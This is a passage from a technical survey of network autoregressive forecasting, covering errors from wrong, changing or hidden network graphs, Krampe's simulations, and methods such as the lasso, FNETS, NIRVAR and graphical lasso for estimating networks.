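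Adding a false neighbour alongside the true one increases the squared forecast error by a quarter as much as replacing the true one, because it moves only half of the weight. When the series are closely correlated, a missing edge is by far the worst mistake, because a wrong neighbour's value still roughly indicates the true neighbour's, and a node without neighbours has no such substitute.

With an own-lag effect of 0.206 and independent innovations of variance 1, the model implies an average squared difference of 2.17 between A and D. The wrong edge then raises E's one-step squared error from 1 to 1.55, which adds 0.11 to the average over the five nodes.

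One wrong edge matters much less for a node with many neighbours. Swapping one of k neighbours for an outsider produces 1/k² of the excess it does for E, because each neighbour has a weight of only 1/k. With uncorrelated series, the excess would be 0.06 for D, which has three neighbours, compared with 0.51 for E, and 0.0002 for a node with 50 neighbours. With the Weibo network effect of 0.09, the excess from giving E the wrong neighbour would be only 0.016.

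### Common movements and refitted coefficients

Under row normalisation and with the same coefficients, a movement common to all nodes fades at the same rate on any graph in which every node has a neighbour. A wrong graph of this kind therefore does not change the forecast of that movement. Papamichalis and colleagues prove that, at every horizon, only differences between nodes contribute to the excess error. In a worldwide recession, for example, a wrong trade network would not harm the forecast of the part of the slump that all economies share.

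So far the forecaster has kept the true coefficients. When the network is hidden or a stand-in is used, the forecaster would instead fit new ones by least squares, which gives the best coefficients available for the wrong graph. Suppose that E has its own network coefficient, that E's own past is uncorrelated with A and D, and that A and D have variance 1 and correlation ρ. With D as the supposed neighbour, the best coefficient is 0.503ρ rather than 0.503. Refitting lowers the excess from 0.253 × 2(1 − ρ) to 0.253 × (1 − ρ²), so a fraction (1 + ρ)/2 of it remains. If A and D are uncorrelated, refitting sets the coefficient to zero and halves the excess, from 0.51 to 0.25. At a correlation of 0.9, it removes only 5% of an excess that is already small, about 0.05.

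In a pooled model, a single wrong edge among hundreds hardly changes the shared coefficient, so E would keep nearly all of its excess error. If most edges are wrong, the coefficient can adjust, and a useless graph should push the network effect towards zero, leaving each node to depend only on its own past. Apart from estimation noise, a refitted pooled model therefore cannot forecast worse one step ahead than the same model without a network.

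This happened to the models with fixed weights at the Brumadinho dam. Liu and colleagues chose how many stages of neighbours to include in these models by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest. The result was zero stages, whatever distance defined an edge, even though GNARID's better weights showed that the neighbours carried information. Conversely, the network effect may stay well above zero on a useless graph if the series share a common movement, because the average of almost any few nodes then helps to measure that movement.

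Refitting can even hide an error completely. Papamichalis and colleagues mix the true weight matrix with that of a complete graph, in which every node is a neighbour of every other. If the complete graph makes up a share α of the mixture, the refitted network effect is β₁/(1 − α). A true effect of 0.3 becomes 0.6 when α is one half, but the one-step forecast does not change. This is because the average over all other nodes depends only on the overall mean and the node's own value, which the constant and the own-lag coefficient can absorb, respectively.

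However, the constant must change with the overall mean from date to date, so the equivalence is exact only for forecasts from a single date. The forecasts differ two steps ahead. In a large network with α = 0.5 and a true effect of 0.3, the difference at every node is about 0.3 times the change the model predicts in the overall mean over the first step.

### How the error changes with the horizon

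If the graph is fixed and the forecaster knows the long-run means, the h-step forecast multiplies today's deviations from those means by Ĝʰ instead of Gʰ. The excess error is then

trace of (Ĝʰ − Gʰ) Γ (Ĝʰ − Gʰ)′,

where Γ is the covariance matrix of the series. Both powers shrink to zero in a stationary model, so the excess must eventually vanish. It may rise first.

Take two blocs of economies with no links between them, and let all members of a bloc move together. With a network effect of 0.5 and an own-lag effect of 0.4, the difference between the blocs shrinks by a factor of 0.90 per step. A forecaster who wrongly gives each economy's partners in the other bloc 5% of the weight would use a factor of 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.85. If the innovations in this difference have variance 1, the errors are:

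| Steps ahead | 0.90ʰ | 0.85ʰ | Excess error | Error with the true graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.850 | 0.013 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.723 | 0.040 | 1.81 |
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.522 | 0.095 | 3.00 |
| 8 | 0.430 | 0.272 | 0.131 | 4.29 |
| 20 | 0.122 | 0.039 | 0.036 | 5.19 |
| 40 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 5.26 |

The excess is ten times as large at eight steps as at one, then shrinks as both forecasts approach the mean. It is at most about 3% of the unavoidable error.

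The excess rises only if the difference is persistent enough. For two positive factors r and r̂, the gap between the forecasts at two steps is r + r̂ times the gap at one step, because r² − r̂² = (r − r̂)(r + r̂). The gap therefore widens only if the factors sum to more than 1. With the Weibo coefficients, the sum would always exceed 1, because the own-lag effect alone is 0.78. With the larger network effect on the five-node graph, most differences between nodes fade so quickly that the gap would shrink from the start.

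Papamichalis and colleagues simulated a sparse network of 100 nodes and compared forecasts made with the true weights to forecasts made with the average of those weights and the complete graph's, using the same coefficients for both. With a network effect of 0.30 and an own-lag effect of 0.35, the typical gap between the two forecasts fell from 0.10 one step ahead to 0.006 eight steps ahead. With effects of 0.55 and 0.50, the gap grew from 0.27 to 0.52. These effects sum to more than 1, so the process is not stationary. Differences between nodes can then keep growing, and the two graphs treat those differences differently.

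#### When the long-run means are wrong

The excess need not vanish if the wrong graph also implies wrong long-run means. In the notation used here, Wu and Leng's formula for the means is (I − G)⁻¹c, where c lists the nodes' constants. If a forecaster keeps the true constants but replaces G with Ĝ, the long-run forecasts will approach (I − Ĝ)⁻¹c instead.

Suppose again that the forecaster mistakes D for E's neighbour, and that A's mean is 10 above D's. One step ahead, the forecast for E is on average 5.03 too low. This error carries into later forecasts through E's own past and through A, which responds to E. In the long run, the forecast for E is on average 6.7 too low and the forecast for A is 2.3 too low. The squared bias in E's forecast grows from 25 to 45 and stays there, even though the graph is fixed and the model is stationary.

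Giving each node its own constant, fitted on the wrong graph, largely prevents this because the constant makes up for the difference between A's and D's means. A model with one shared constant also avoids the problem, since row normalisation gives all nodes the same mean on any graph. The risk is in models whose constants differ only through known traits such as gender, because they have too few coefficients to correct the mean of every node.

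#### When the edges change

A separate constant no longer protects the forecast when the network changes. Even if the constant is exactly right for the true sequence of networks, the forecast will miss whenever the forecaster predicts the wrong edge. Edges also become harder to predict at longer horizons, as Krampe notes of the network forecasts in a simulation, where the forecaster's loss grows with the horizon.

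Krampe's three-node example shows how large the effect can be. Node 3 follows either node 1, which has mean 10, or node 2, which has mean −10, with a coefficient of 1. The forecaster last observed which edge was in use one date before the latest values of the series. The best forecast weights the two nodes by the probability that node 3 will follow each. A simpler method assumes that the last recorded edge will remain in use, much as Krampe did with the trade network.

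| Steps ahead | Probability that the last recorded edge is in use | Excess error, best forecast | Excess error, last edge kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 19 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.905 | 34 | 38 |
| 3 | 0.865 | 47 | 54 |
| 4 | 0.828 | 57 | 69 |
| Very many | 0.500 | 100 | 200 |

If the innovations have variance 1 and the future edges are known, the squared error would be 1 at one step ahead and 2 at all later steps. Nearly all the error therefore comes from not knowing the edge, even for a forecaster who knows every coefficient and probability exactly. Assuming that the last edge persists is almost as accurate as the best forecast at first, but has twice the error in the long run.

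The growth in this example comes from the difference in means. If nodes 1 and 2 both had mean zero, the excess of the best forecast would be about 0.1 at one step and exactly zero from two steps on. Their values beyond the next date would be unpredictable, so it would not matter which of them node 3 followed. More generally, if all nodes in a stationary model have the same long-run mean whatever the network, the known-network forecast also returns to that mean, and the advantage of knowing the future edges disappears at long horizons.

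## When the network changes: forecasts with the future network known and with it predicted

In two simulations, Krampe measured how much accuracy forecasts one to four steps ahead lose when the future networks must be predicted. If n is the date of the last observation of the series, the known-network forecast uses the true networks for dates n to n + 3, while the estimated-network forecast uses predictions of them made from the earlier networks. Both use the same estimated coefficients, so any difference between their errors comes from the predicted networks.

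### Four nodes whose edges come and go

In the first simulation, four nodes form a ring. Node 1 responds to node 2, node 2 to node 3, node 3 to node 4, and node 4 to node 1. Each of these effects has a coefficient of 0.7 while its edge is present and zero otherwise. Each node also responds to its own past, with a coefficient of 0.25, through a self-loop that also appears and disappears. Three other edges appear and disappear too, but their coefficients are always zero. The innovations have variance 1 and means of −1, 4, −9 and 16, which act as the constants of the four equations.

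Every edge follows its own Markov chain:

| Influence | Chance of staying, if present | Chance of appearing, if absent | Share of dates present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node 2 on node 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 25% |
| Node 3 on node 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 50% |
| Node 4 on node 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 50% |
| Node 1 on node 4 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 30% |
| Each node on itself | 0.95 | 0.05 | 50% |

Krampe fitted a Markov chain to the record of each edge, used it to predict the future networks, and averaged the errors over the four nodes and 1,000 runs. With 200 dates, the errors were:

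| Forecast | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-wise model, known network | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.14 | 1.16 |
| Edge-wise model, predicted network | 1.11 | 2.63 | 3.55 | 4.09 |
| LNAR, known network | 1.71 | 2.04 | 2.20 | 2.30 |
| LNAR, predicted network | 1.74 | 2.88 | 3.71 | 4.30 |
| VAR, no network | 2.63 | 3.30 | 3.69 | 4.01 |

With the true future networks, the edge-wise model's error is close to the minimum of 1 at one step ahead and rises only slightly after that. With predicted networks, its error is 10% larger at one step and 3.5 times as large at four. It still beats the VAR, which doesn't use the network, up to three steps ahead, but the VAR is slightly better at four.

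LNAR does worse because it has the wrong form for this process. It uses one coefficient for all of a node's neighbours, including those that have no effect on it, and it keeps the own-lag effect constant although the self-loops appear and disappear. Its one-step error is 1.69 even with the true networks and 500 dates.

A longer record barely reduces the error when the networks must be predicted. Between 50 and 500 dates, the four-step error of the edge-wise model falls from 1.61 to 1.15 with the true networks, but only from 4.14 to 4.10 with predicted ones. More dates improve the estimates of the coefficients and of the edges' transition probabilities, but the forecaster still cannot know which edges will change next. Krampe shows that the one-step error approaches its minimum as the record grows if the network of date n is available. Otherwise, the forecaster has to predict that network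 first. The VAR improves more with extra data, but it has a lower four-step error than the edge-wise model only with 100 or more dates.

Krampe attributes most of the deterioration at longer horizons to the network forecast, which was the same at all four horizons. Repeatedly picking each edge's most likely next state can produce such a constant forecast. For an edge that keeps its state with probability 0.95 at each date, as in Krampe's three-node example, a forecast of no change becomes less reliable with the horizon but remains the best guess. After four dates, it is still right with probability 0.828. The edge from node 2 to node 1 is harder to predict. If it is present, it will most likely be present at the next date, so picking the most likely state each time predicts that it will stay forever. But the probability that it is present falls from 0.70 after one date to 0.52 after two,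 0.41 after three and 0.35 after four.

As in the three-node example, weighting an edge by its probability would forecast better than treating its most likely state as certain. After four dates, the edge from node 3 to node 2 has a probability of only 0.51 of being in its original state, so weighting would nearly halve the squared error this edge adds. The VAR does something similar without using the network. Its coefficients reflect the average effect of edges that appear and disappear, and its forecasts drift towards the long-run mean as the horizon grows. This helps explain why the VAR catches up.

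### The scale of the errors

Krampe labels the figures in the first simulation as mean squared errors, but its design implies that they are square roots. With the true networks, the two-step error consists of the latest innovation and the part of the previous innovation that has passed through the edges. Averaged over the four nodes, its smallest possible mean square is

1 + ¼ × (0.7² × 1.55 + 0.25² × 2) = 1.22,

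where 1.55 is the average number of effective edges present between different nodes and 2 is the average number of self-loops. No forecast can have a smaller error on average, yet the published figure with 500 dates is 1.11. The square root of 1.22 is 1.10.

The VAR's errors confirm this. Node 4 has a mean of about 18, so its edge to node 3 raises node 3 by about 13. A forecaster who knows only whether this edge was present one date earlier faces a 5% chance that it has since changed. This adds 0.95 × 0.05 × 13², or about 8, to the squared error for node 3 and about 2 to the average over four nodes, which brings the minimum one-step mean squared error without the network of date n to about 3. The VAR never uses the network, and its published one-step error with 500 dates is 2.60, which is too low to be a mean squared error. As a root mean squared error, it corresponds to a mean square of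 6.8, which is possible.

On the squared scale, predicting the network raises the edge-wise model's four-step error about 12-fold, from 1.35 to 16.7. The ranking of the models does not change. The one-step errors of 1.24, 1.07 and 1.01 with 50, 100 and 200 dates would also be square roots, and squaring them gives 1.54, 1.14 and 1.02.

The small loss at one step is hard to explain if the forecaster didn't have the network of date n. The one-step error of 1.11 has a square of 1.23, far below the minimum of about 3 for forecasts made without that network. The one-step forecasts therefore probably used it, or something very close to it, in which case the two-step forecasts were the first to depend on a predicted network. A rough calculation on this assumption, with each edge predicted to take its most likely next state, gives a two-step root error of about 2.6, close to the published values of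 2.63 to 2.76 with 100 or more dates. The 10% loss probably understates the loss of accuracy from predicting the network even one date ahead.

The large innovation means make this a severe test. In Krampe's design, not knowing the network of date n adds more than 4 to the smallest possible one-step squared error. If the innovation means were all zero, it would add only about 0.1, because a changed edge would add or remove a neighbour's random fluctuations rather than a constant shift of 13.

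### From 10 to 500 nodes

The second simulation has 10, 33, 100 or 500 nodes and 100, 200 or 500 dates. Krampe generated the networks from Krivitsky and Handcock's separable temporal exponential random graph model (STERGM). Exponential random graph models give each possible graph a probability that depends on features such as its number of edges. The separable temporal version has separate coefficients for the formation of new edges and the dissolution of existing ones.

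Krampe used a dissolution coefficient of 4, which is the log odds that an existing edge survives to the next date. An edge therefore has a 98.2% probability of surviving to the next date and lasts about 56 dates on average. The formation coefficient depends on the size of the network, so that nodes have about five neighbours on average. With 500 nodes, about 4,000 edge changes occur over 100 dates.

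The series follow an LNAR model with one lag and row-normalised weights. In a network of d nodes, node r has an own-lag coefficient of 0.9r/d and a network coefficient of 0.9(d − r)/d, so nodes depend mostly on their neighbours when r is small and mostly on their own past when r is close to d. The innovations have variance 5 and means of −1, 2, −3 and so on, alternating in sign up to d in absolute value.

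Krampe predicted the networks in two ways. In the first, he fitted a STERGM to the past networks and simulated it forward from the last recorded one. In the second, he fitted a separate Markov chain to each possible edge. The benchmark VAR also used some network information, because Krampe set its coefficients to zero for pairs of nodes that had never been linked. Another competitor was a sparse VAR that did not use the network and was fitted by the lasso, which penalises the absolute size of the coefficients.

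The table shows mean squared errors divided by that of the VAR, averaged over the four horizons and the three record lengths.

| Forecast | 10 nodes | 33 nodes | 100 nodes | 500 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LNAR, known network | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| LNAR, STERGM prediction | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| LNAR, Markov chain prediction | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Edge-wise model, known network | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
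| Edge-wise model, STERGM prediction | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Edge-wise model, Markov chain prediction | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| VAR | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Lasso VAR, one lag | 2.99 | 5.35 | 6.35 | 7.88 |
| Lasso VAR, two lags | 3.24 | 5.71 | 6.68 | 8.09 |

With the true networks, LNAR had a one-step error between 5.0 and 5.3 at every size, almost the minimum of 5. These errors are therefore on the squared scale, unlike those of the first simulation. With networks predicted by STERGM, LNAR lost most of this advantage but still beat the VAR at every size, record length and horizon.

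The lasso VAR did far worse than the VAR that Krampe restricted with the network. With 500 nodes, the lasso has to select from 500 coefficients per lag in each equation, sometimes using only 100 dates. A list of the pairs that have ever been linked therefore helps even a forecaster who does not try to predict the next network.

The edge-wise model also has the right form here, but too many coefficients. With 500 nodes and 100 dates, its one-step error was 5,500 with the true networks, while LNAR's was 6,900 with predicted ones. In this setting, estimating a separate coefficient for every edge raised the error nearly as much as not knowing the future network.

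A longer record did not solve this problem in the largest networks. Krampe suggests that this is because nodes acquire new neighbours over time, so a longer record means more coefficients to estimate. The formation and dissolution rates imply that a node in the 500-node network has had about 14 different neighbours after 100 dates and about 50 after 500. With 500 nodes and 500 dates, the edge-wise model had a larger four-step error than the VAR even with the true networks, 110,000 against 84,000. The edge-wise model's error was only 32,000 at three steps, so some of the fitted models were probably unstable.

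Krampe concludes that both network models outperform the VAR when the STERGM predicts the network. This is true of the averages in the table, but the edge-wise model has larger errors than the VAR in some cases. With 100 nodes, for example, its one-step error was 500 with 200 dates and 460 with 500 dates, while the VAR's was 480 and 430.

In the first simulation the VAR caught up with LNAR as the horizon grew, but in the second it fell further behind. With 500 nodes and 100 dates, LNAR's error with STERGM predictions was 58% of the VAR's at one step and 37% at four. Two differences between the simulations probably explain this. Edges in the second simulation change slowly, so a predicted network stays useful for longer. The VAR also has many more coefficients to estimate than in the four-node case, and errors in them compound with each forecast step.

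### Does the loss grow with the number of nodes?

Krampe notes that the accuracy LNAR loses when the future network is unknown seems to grow with the number of nodes. With 100 dates, predicting the network with a STERGM instead of knowing it raises the one-step error from 5.1 to 8.3 for 10 nodes, and from 5.3 to 6,900 for 500 nodes.

But the innovation means also grow with the network. In the 500-node network they reach 500 in absolute value and alternate in sign, while the standard deviation of the innovations is only 2.2. If one of a node's five neighbours is replaced by a node whose value is 500 higher, the neighbours' average rises by 100. Multiplying all the means by ten would multiply the part of the excess error they cause by 100, even if the network and its predictability stayed the same.

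We can remove this effect by dividing the excess error by the average squared innovation mean, which is (d + 1)(2d + 1)/6 for d nodes. The calculation below uses Krampe's published errors for LNAR with STERGM predictions and 100 dates.

| Nodes | Average squared innovation mean | Excess, 1 step | Ratio, 1 step | Excess, 4 steps | Ratio, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38.5 | 3.2 | 0.083 | 21 | 0.56 |
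| 33 | 380 | 36 | 0.094 | 231 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 3,384 | 275 | 0.081 | 1,790 | 0.53 |
| 500 | 83,584 | 6,895 | 0.082 | 44,000 | 0.53 |

The one-step ratio stays between 0.08 and 0.09 while the excess grows 2,000-fold, so almost all of the growth comes from the scale of the series. The same is true at four steps. With Markov chain predictions, the one-step ratio is higher, between 0.14 and 0.16, but it does not rise with the number of nodes either. This is plausible because in every network a node has about five neighbours and edges last equally long.

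Krampe's results therefore give no reason to expect that more nodes alone make the network harder to predict. The loss would grow if the nodes' means also became more widely spread, or perhaps if edges changed more often. The loss does grow with the forecast horizon at every network size; with 100 dates, the ratio is more than six times as large at four steps as at one.

### Separate chains, pooled chains and simulated futures

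STERGM prediction beat the separate Markov chains because it estimates the probabilities of edge formation and dissolution from all pairs of nodes together. With only one formation and one dissolution coefficient, a STERGM is itself a set of independent Markov chains, one for each pair, with the same two probabilities for all pairs, so it captures no more complicated patterns than the separate chains do. Each separate chain is estimated only from its own pair's record, and since an edge lasts 56 dates on average, 100 dates may contain one change or none.

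Pooling therefore probably explains the STERGM's advantage, just as it helps in estimating a shared network effect. With 100 dates, the separate chains had 1.7 to 1.8 times the one-step excess error of the STERGM. With 500 dates, the factor fell to between 1.5 and 1.6 for the three smaller networks but stayed at 1.8 for the largest. The comparison favours the STERGM because Krampe generated the networks from the same kind of model. If some edges were much more stable than others, as in the four-node example, shared probabilities would be wrong.

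Part of the STERGM's loss was avoidable. Krampe simulated a future from the fitted model and used it as if it were the prediction, which adds the randomness of the simulation to that of the real network. Let F(N) be the forecast of a node's value for a future sequence of networks N. If the fitted model is right, the true sequence N and the simulated sequence N′ are independent draws from the same distribution, and the excess error is

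E[(F(N) − F(N′))²] = 2 Var F(N).

If the forecaster instead simulates m futures and averages the m forecasts, the excess error is (1 + 1/m) Var F(N). With 100 futures, it is 1% above the minimum and about half the excess error from a single future. The formula holds at every horizon as long as the future networks do not depend on the innovations, as in Krampe's simulations. Averaging the forecasts also accounts for how networks at successive dates are related, which averaging the networks first would ignore.

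Keeping the last network would probably have done almost as well at one step. An existing edge disappears with probability p = 0.018. The expected squared error in predicting its presence is p = 0.0180 if the forecaster assumes no change, p(1 − p) = 0.0177 with the exact probability, and 2p(1 − p) = 0.0354 with a single simulated future. Krampe kept the last network in the GDP forecasts but did not include this method in the simulations.

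### Predicting the network and the series together

Krampe's framework allows the series to influence the network, as growth influences trade, but the forecaster still models the two separately. In both simulations, the network changes independently of the series. When the series do influence the network, they contain information about its future that a separate network model does not use.

He and Hoff (2017), in *Multiplicative Coevolution Regression Models for Longitudinal Networks and Nodal Attributes*, had already proposed a model with influence in both directions. With one series per node and an undirected network, it consists of two equations:

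yᵢⱼ,ₜ₊₁ = μᵢⱼ + αyᵢⱼ,ₜ + h xᵢ,ₜxⱼ,ₜ + error

xᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = θᵢ + a xᵢ,ₜ + c × (sum of yᵢⱼ,ₜxⱼ,ₜ over the other nodes j) + error

Here yᵢⱼ is the strength of the tie between nodes i and j, and xᵢ is the value of node i. The coefficient c measures contagion, the influence of a node's contacts on its value, and corresponds to the network effect. The coefficient h measures homophily. If h is positive, nodes whose values are large and share a sign form stronger ties. If h is zero, each tie follows its own autoregression, and the forecaster can predict the network separately from the node values.

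Although the equations contain products, the past values are known and each equation is linear in its coefficients, so He and Hoff estimate both by least squares. They apply extended versions to monthly interactions between 50 countries over ten years, and to friendships and delinquency among 26 high-school students.

If all the errors are independent, putting the one-step forecasts of ties and values back into the equations gives the correct two-step forecast. From three steps on, this method is only approximate, because a shock to one node's value then affects both its ties and its neighbours' values, so the expected value of their product no longer equals the product of their expected values. The forecaster can again simulate many futures and average them. The simple limit on the coefficients that guarantees stationarity in the pooled model does not apply here, because the ties are not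 normalised and large values can strengthen the ties that transmit them.

Mantziou, Cucuringu and colleagues (2023) avoid these products in *The GNAR-edge model* by treating the edges as additional series. In their model, the weight of an edge depends on its own past and on the average past weight of edges that share a node with it. They developed it for monthly payments between 90 British industries over 91 months. Payments linked 7,152 of the 8,100 possible pairs, and few links appeared or vanished, so they kept the set of edges fixed and modelled only the amounts. Weights predicted this way could replace the last recorded weights in a network autoregression.

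Mantziou, Hötte and colleagues (2024), in *GDP nowcasting with large-scale inter-industry payment data in real time*, model edges and nodes together in GNAR-ex. An industry's growth depends on its own past growth, the past growth of neighbouring industries, and the past growth of payments on its own and neighbouring edges. Payment growth in turn depends on past payments and on the growth of the industries involved. The model is a restricted VAR, so recursive forecasts are straightforward. But payments enter as extra predictors and do not change the neighbours' weights. If an industry's payments shift from one supplier to another, GNAR-ex does not give the new supplier's growth more influence, whereas Krampe's model does.

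In simulations with 20 nodes, GNAR-ex forecast better than separate models for each series and better than a lasso-type VAR, but it did about equally well with and without the neighbour terms. Mantziou and colleagues also used it to predict total British GDP one month ahead for nine successive data releases, using 32 industries and 231 payment links and averaging forecasts from models with one to nine lags. The average had a smaller error than automatically selected single-series models in eight of the nine releases, but it beat a random walk with drift in only four. Its mean relative error over all nine was about 2.7%, compared with 1.0% for the random walk. These tests do not show how well the model predicts edges for use in forecasts further ahead, because a one-month-ahead forecast needs only past payments.

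Other work improves the network model itself. *Autoregressive Networks* (2020) develops theory and estimation methods for networks whose edges follow independent Markov chains, as in Krampe's first simulation. *Autoregressive networks with dependent edges* (2024) lets the probability that an edge appears or disappears depend on the rest of the past network. For example, two people with many mutual friends could be more likely to become friends. The forecaster can calculate every edge's probability one step ahead from the recorded networks, but probabilities further ahead depend on networks that are still uncertain, so they will usually require simulation. Among neural methods, *Learning Attribute-Structure Co-Evolutions in Dynamic Graphs* (2020) aims to forecast node values and edges together. In its co-authorship example, a new collaboration changes what a researcher works on, which affects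 later collaborations.

Several recent network autoregressions do not predict the network. *GNAR-HARX Models for Realised Volatility* (2025) allows the network to vary over time but requires it to be supplied from outside the model. *From Causal Discovery to Dynamic Causal Inference in Neural Time Series* (2026) keeps the edges fixed and lets the strength of each node's influence change smoothly, so its influence on all the nodes it affects rises or falls together. *NIRVAR* (2024), a method for unobserved networks, assumes the network is fixed and mentions a changing network as a possible extension.

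## When the network is fixed but hidden: estimating it from the series

If nobody has recorded the network, the forecaster has to infer it from the series being forecast. With 100 series there are 9,900 possible directed edges between different nodes, but the data may cover only a few hundred dates. Every method therefore needs an assumption that narrows the choice of network, most commonly that each series has only a few neighbours.

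### Sparse VARs and the lasso

The lasso fits a VAR by minimising the sum of squared errors plus a penalty, a constant λ times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The penalty pulls every coefficient towards zero and makes the smallest ones exactly zero. For example, if the predictors are uncorrelated and the penalty shifts each coefficient by up to 0.1, a least squares estimate of 0.35 becomes 0.25 and one of 0.06 becomes 0. The nonzero coefficients are the estimated directed edges. A larger λ gives a sparser graph, and forecasters often choose λ by cross-validation.

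If each of p series depends on at most s others and the record has n dates, the error in the coefficients of one equation is of order √(s log p / n). Barigozzi, Cho and Owens (2023) use this rate as the benchmark for their method in *FNETS*. If the s neighbours were known, least squares would have an error of order √(s/n), so not knowing them increases the error by a factor of about √(log p). When the predictors are uncorrelated with variance 1, the squared coefficient error equals the excess forecast error one step ahead. The table gives the squared errors for s = 5, n = 200 and innovations of variance 1, ignoring constants.

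| Model | 100 series | 1,000 series |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model on the true graph | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| Separate coefficients, neighbours known | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Lasso, neighbours unknown | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| VAR with all coefficients | 0.5 | no unique solution |

Increasing the number of series tenfold raises the lasso's error by only half, which is why the method is popular for large systems. But the pooled model is far more precise when its restrictions are right, because the lasso estimates each node's equation from that node's record alone.

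The rate holds only for a stable, sparse VAR. In Krampe's simulation of a changing network with 500 nodes, the lasso VAR had about eight times the error of a VAR restricted to pairs of nodes that had shared an edge at some point.

Recovering the exact set of edges is harder than forecasting. The lasso tends to keep some small false coefficients, so Barigozzi and colleagues set all estimates below a threshold to zero. They prove that this recovers the right edges if every true nonzero coefficient is at least twice the threshold, which is of order √(s log p / n). With five neighbours per node, 100 series and true coefficients of 0.1, this would require about 9,000 dates if the constant were 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a forecaster can tolerate missing a few weak edges, though such errors matter more to someone who wants to interpret the graph.

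### Removing common factors first

Sparse methods have trouble when one force moves all the series. In a financial crisis, the volatility of every bank's shares rises together, so each series is correlated with all the others and almost any of them can serve as a predictor. The theory behind the lasso excludes this case by assuming that the largest eigenvalue of the spectral density matrix, which measures the strongest shared movement, stays bounded as series are added. In data on 46 US financial companies, Barigozzi and colleagues found that this eigenvalue grew roughly in proportion to the number of companies.

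Their method, FNETS, therefore splits each series into a part driven by a few common factors and a remainder that follows a sparse VAR. It first estimates how the series vary together at each frequency, from slow swings to fast ones, and attributes the strongest patterns to the factors. Subtracting the factors' contribution leaves the covariances of the remainder at each lag. The Yule–Walker equations relate these covariances to the VAR coefficients, so FNETS can estimate the coefficients with a lasso penalty without reconstructing the remainder at every date. The nonzero coefficients form a directed network. FNETS also estimates two undirected networks, one for links between innovations at the same date and one that combines these links with the lagged effects.

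Estimating the factors adds to the error. If the factors can act with lags of any length, the best rate for the covariances is about (log(np)/n)^(1/3), plus a term of order 1/√p. Halving the first term takes roughly eight times as many dates, compared with four times as many under the ordinary lasso rate. The second term shrinks as series are added, because the factors can be estimated more accurately from more series. If a finite number of factors affect the series only at the same date, the first term is the ordinary lasso rate, √(log p / n). These rates assume that the factors are strong and that the innovations don't have very heavy tails.

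Barigozzi and colleagues forecast the volatility of the 46 stocks one day ahead for every trading day of 2012, using the preceding 252 days each time. They divided each day's squared error by the squared size of the outcome. This ratio averaged 0.726 for the better version of FNETS and 0.757 for separate autoregressions. FarmPredict, an earlier method that adds factors and a lasso VAR to separate autoregressions, averaged 0.762, slightly worse than the autoregressions alone.

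The test is fair in that every forecast used only earlier data. But it does not show that the estimated network helped, because there was no forecast from the factors alone for comparison. Barigozzi and colleagues attribute the good result mainly to the factors.

They also estimated the network separately for each of the four years from March 2006 to February 2010. It had few edges in the first year and many more in the second, and different companies were prominent in later years. Either the links changed during the financial crisis or the estimates are unstable, and both possibilities are a problem for a forecaster who wants to treat the network as fixed.

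NIRVAR assumes that the series fall into groups, rather than that each has few neighbours. It represents each series as a point, with series that move together placed close together, and sorts the points into clusters. It then fits a VAR in which each series may depend only on members of its own cluster. With 100 series in ten equal clusters, this leaves 1,000 of the 10,000 coefficients per lag, and least squares can estimate them without a penalty. Because the model sets all coefficients between clusters to zero, how much a wrong grouping harms the forecasts depends on how much influence runs between clusters, for example from suppliers in one industry to customers in another. In tests on financial, macroeconomic and transport data, NIRVAR forecast better out of sample than competing factor and network models.

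### Graphs of conditional dependence

Two series can be correlated just because both respond to a third, as D and E both respond to A in the five-node graph. A conditional independence graph removes many of these indirect connections. It has an edge between two series only if each contains information about the other that is not in the past, present or future values of the remaining series.

To estimate this graph, the forecaster first estimates the spectral density matrix, which contains the variances and covariances of the series at each frequency. Two series are conditionally independent exactly when their entry in the inverse of this matrix is zero at every frequency. Inverting the estimated matrix would magnify its errors, so the time series graphical lasso estimates the inverse directly and penalises its off-diagonal entries. The forecaster then combines each entry across all frequencies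 and draws an edge between two series unless their combined entry is practically zero.

Shelley, Boetti and colleagues (2026), in *Network Estimation for Stationary Time Series*, replace the frequencies with time scales, using wavelets, which are waves localised in time. They estimate one sparse inverse matrix per scale, find the two scales whose graphs agree best, and keep every edge that appears in either graph.

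The result is still not the network that a GNAR model needs. For a one-lag model with independent innovations of equal variance, the inverse of the spectral density matrix at frequency zero is proportional to

(I − G)′(I − G) = I − G − G′ + G′G.

The entry of G′G for nodes i and j is the sum of gₖᵢgₖⱼ over all nodes k. It is nonzero if i and j both influence some node k, even if neither influences the other. Once we know the value of their common target, the value of one node helps us infer the value of the other. On the five-node graph, these entries add edges between A and B, A and C, and D and E, which raises the number of edges from five to eight out of a possible ten.

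The extra edges are usually weaker. With a network effect of 0.503 and an own-lag effect of 0.206, the five true edges have entries between 0.27 and 0.60 in absolute value, and the three extra edges between 0.03 and 0.06. Shelley and colleagues therefore sort the estimated entries into two clusters and keep the edges in the cluster further from zero. The resulting network is undirected, so it suits models in which neighbours influence each other.

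For a suitable penalty, their theory shows that the error in each entry of the inverse matrix is at most of order √(Pᵃ log₂T / T), where P is the number of series, T is the number of dates and a > 2. For this bound to shrink, T must grow faster than P². With 25 series and 1,024 dates, P² log₂T / T is already about 6, so the bound is of little use. Recovering the graph exactly also requires that the true entries are not too small and that absent edges are not too hard to distinguish from present ones. The proofs cover a single time scale, not the choice of scales or the clustering.

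In simulations the method did much better than these bounds might suggest. The first two columns of percentages in the table show how well it recovered the network of one-lag GNAR processes. The network coefficient was 0.85 except in the last row, where it was 0.55.

| Network | Dates | True edges found | Found edges that are true | Rough share of the neighbours' value kept |
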